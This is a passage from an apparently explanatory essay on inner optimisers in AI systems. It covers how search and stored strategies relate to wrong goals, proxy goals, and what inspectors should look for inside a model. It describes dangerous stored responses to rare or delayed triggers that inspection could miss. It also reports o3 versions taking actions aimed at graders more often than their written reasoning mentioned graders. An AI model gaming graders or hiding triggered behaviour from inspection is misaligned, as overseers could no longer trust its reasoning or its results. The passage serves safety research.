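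Search therefore probably makes a wrong goal more dangerous, especially in situations unlike those in training. The absence of search gives less protection the more situations training covered. A stored strategy learned from one game level can do little outside that level, but one learned from a vast range of tasks might be competent nearly everywhere people use it.

An inner optimiser can also depend on stored results. Working out how every action affects the training objective would be slow, so training may build in substitute goals that usually go along with it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of humans, who care about food and pain directly. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Such substitutes save time but are a common source of wrong goals. A penalty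 on slow answers therefore discourages search, but also encourages substitutes in any system that does search.

### What to look for inside a model

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that developers might select systems partly by their internal workings instead of almost entirely by their results. In 2019 they thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an inner optimiser, because the tools for inspecting networks were limited and nobody had a general and precise definition. The tools have since improved enough for researchers to find plans in a Sokoban network and alter them. What inspectors should look for depends on which view of goal-directed behaviour is right.

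If Flint's AI hypothesis is true and "AI-like" cognition includes comparing options, then any system that could take control of a large part of the world must contain machinery for comparing options. Inspectors could then rule out the worst outcomes by showing that a system has no such machinery. If bacteria also count as having AI-like cognition, the hypothesis is much less useful to inspectors.

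If itaibn0 is right, a thorough inspection could find no search and still miss the danger, because the dangerous ability might be a stored answer, like the arrangement of gliders that breaks through a barrier. Inspectors would have to check what the stored responses do. This would be easier where the system faces only a few dozen kinds of situation, rather than 2^117, and that low variety is also what makes a stored strategy possible. Inspectors could still miss a response to a rare trigger, or end a test too early to see a response that comes after a long delay.

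Garrabrant's conjecture gives inspectors a reason to examine the training process as well as the weights. A record of the tasks, rewards and order of training shows what training selected for, and Brown and Young's results suggest that it can help predict a system's later preferences. But the record can't resolve distinctions that never mattered in training, such as whether the agent was heading for red things or for doors.

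If feedback is enough for goal-directed behaviour, inspectors need to find which signal the system acts on, whether or not it plans. For the agent with the red doors, they could look for the internal numbers that represent "red" and "door", change each separately, and see which change sends the agent somewhere else. Reading a language model's written reasoning is easier but less complete. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.
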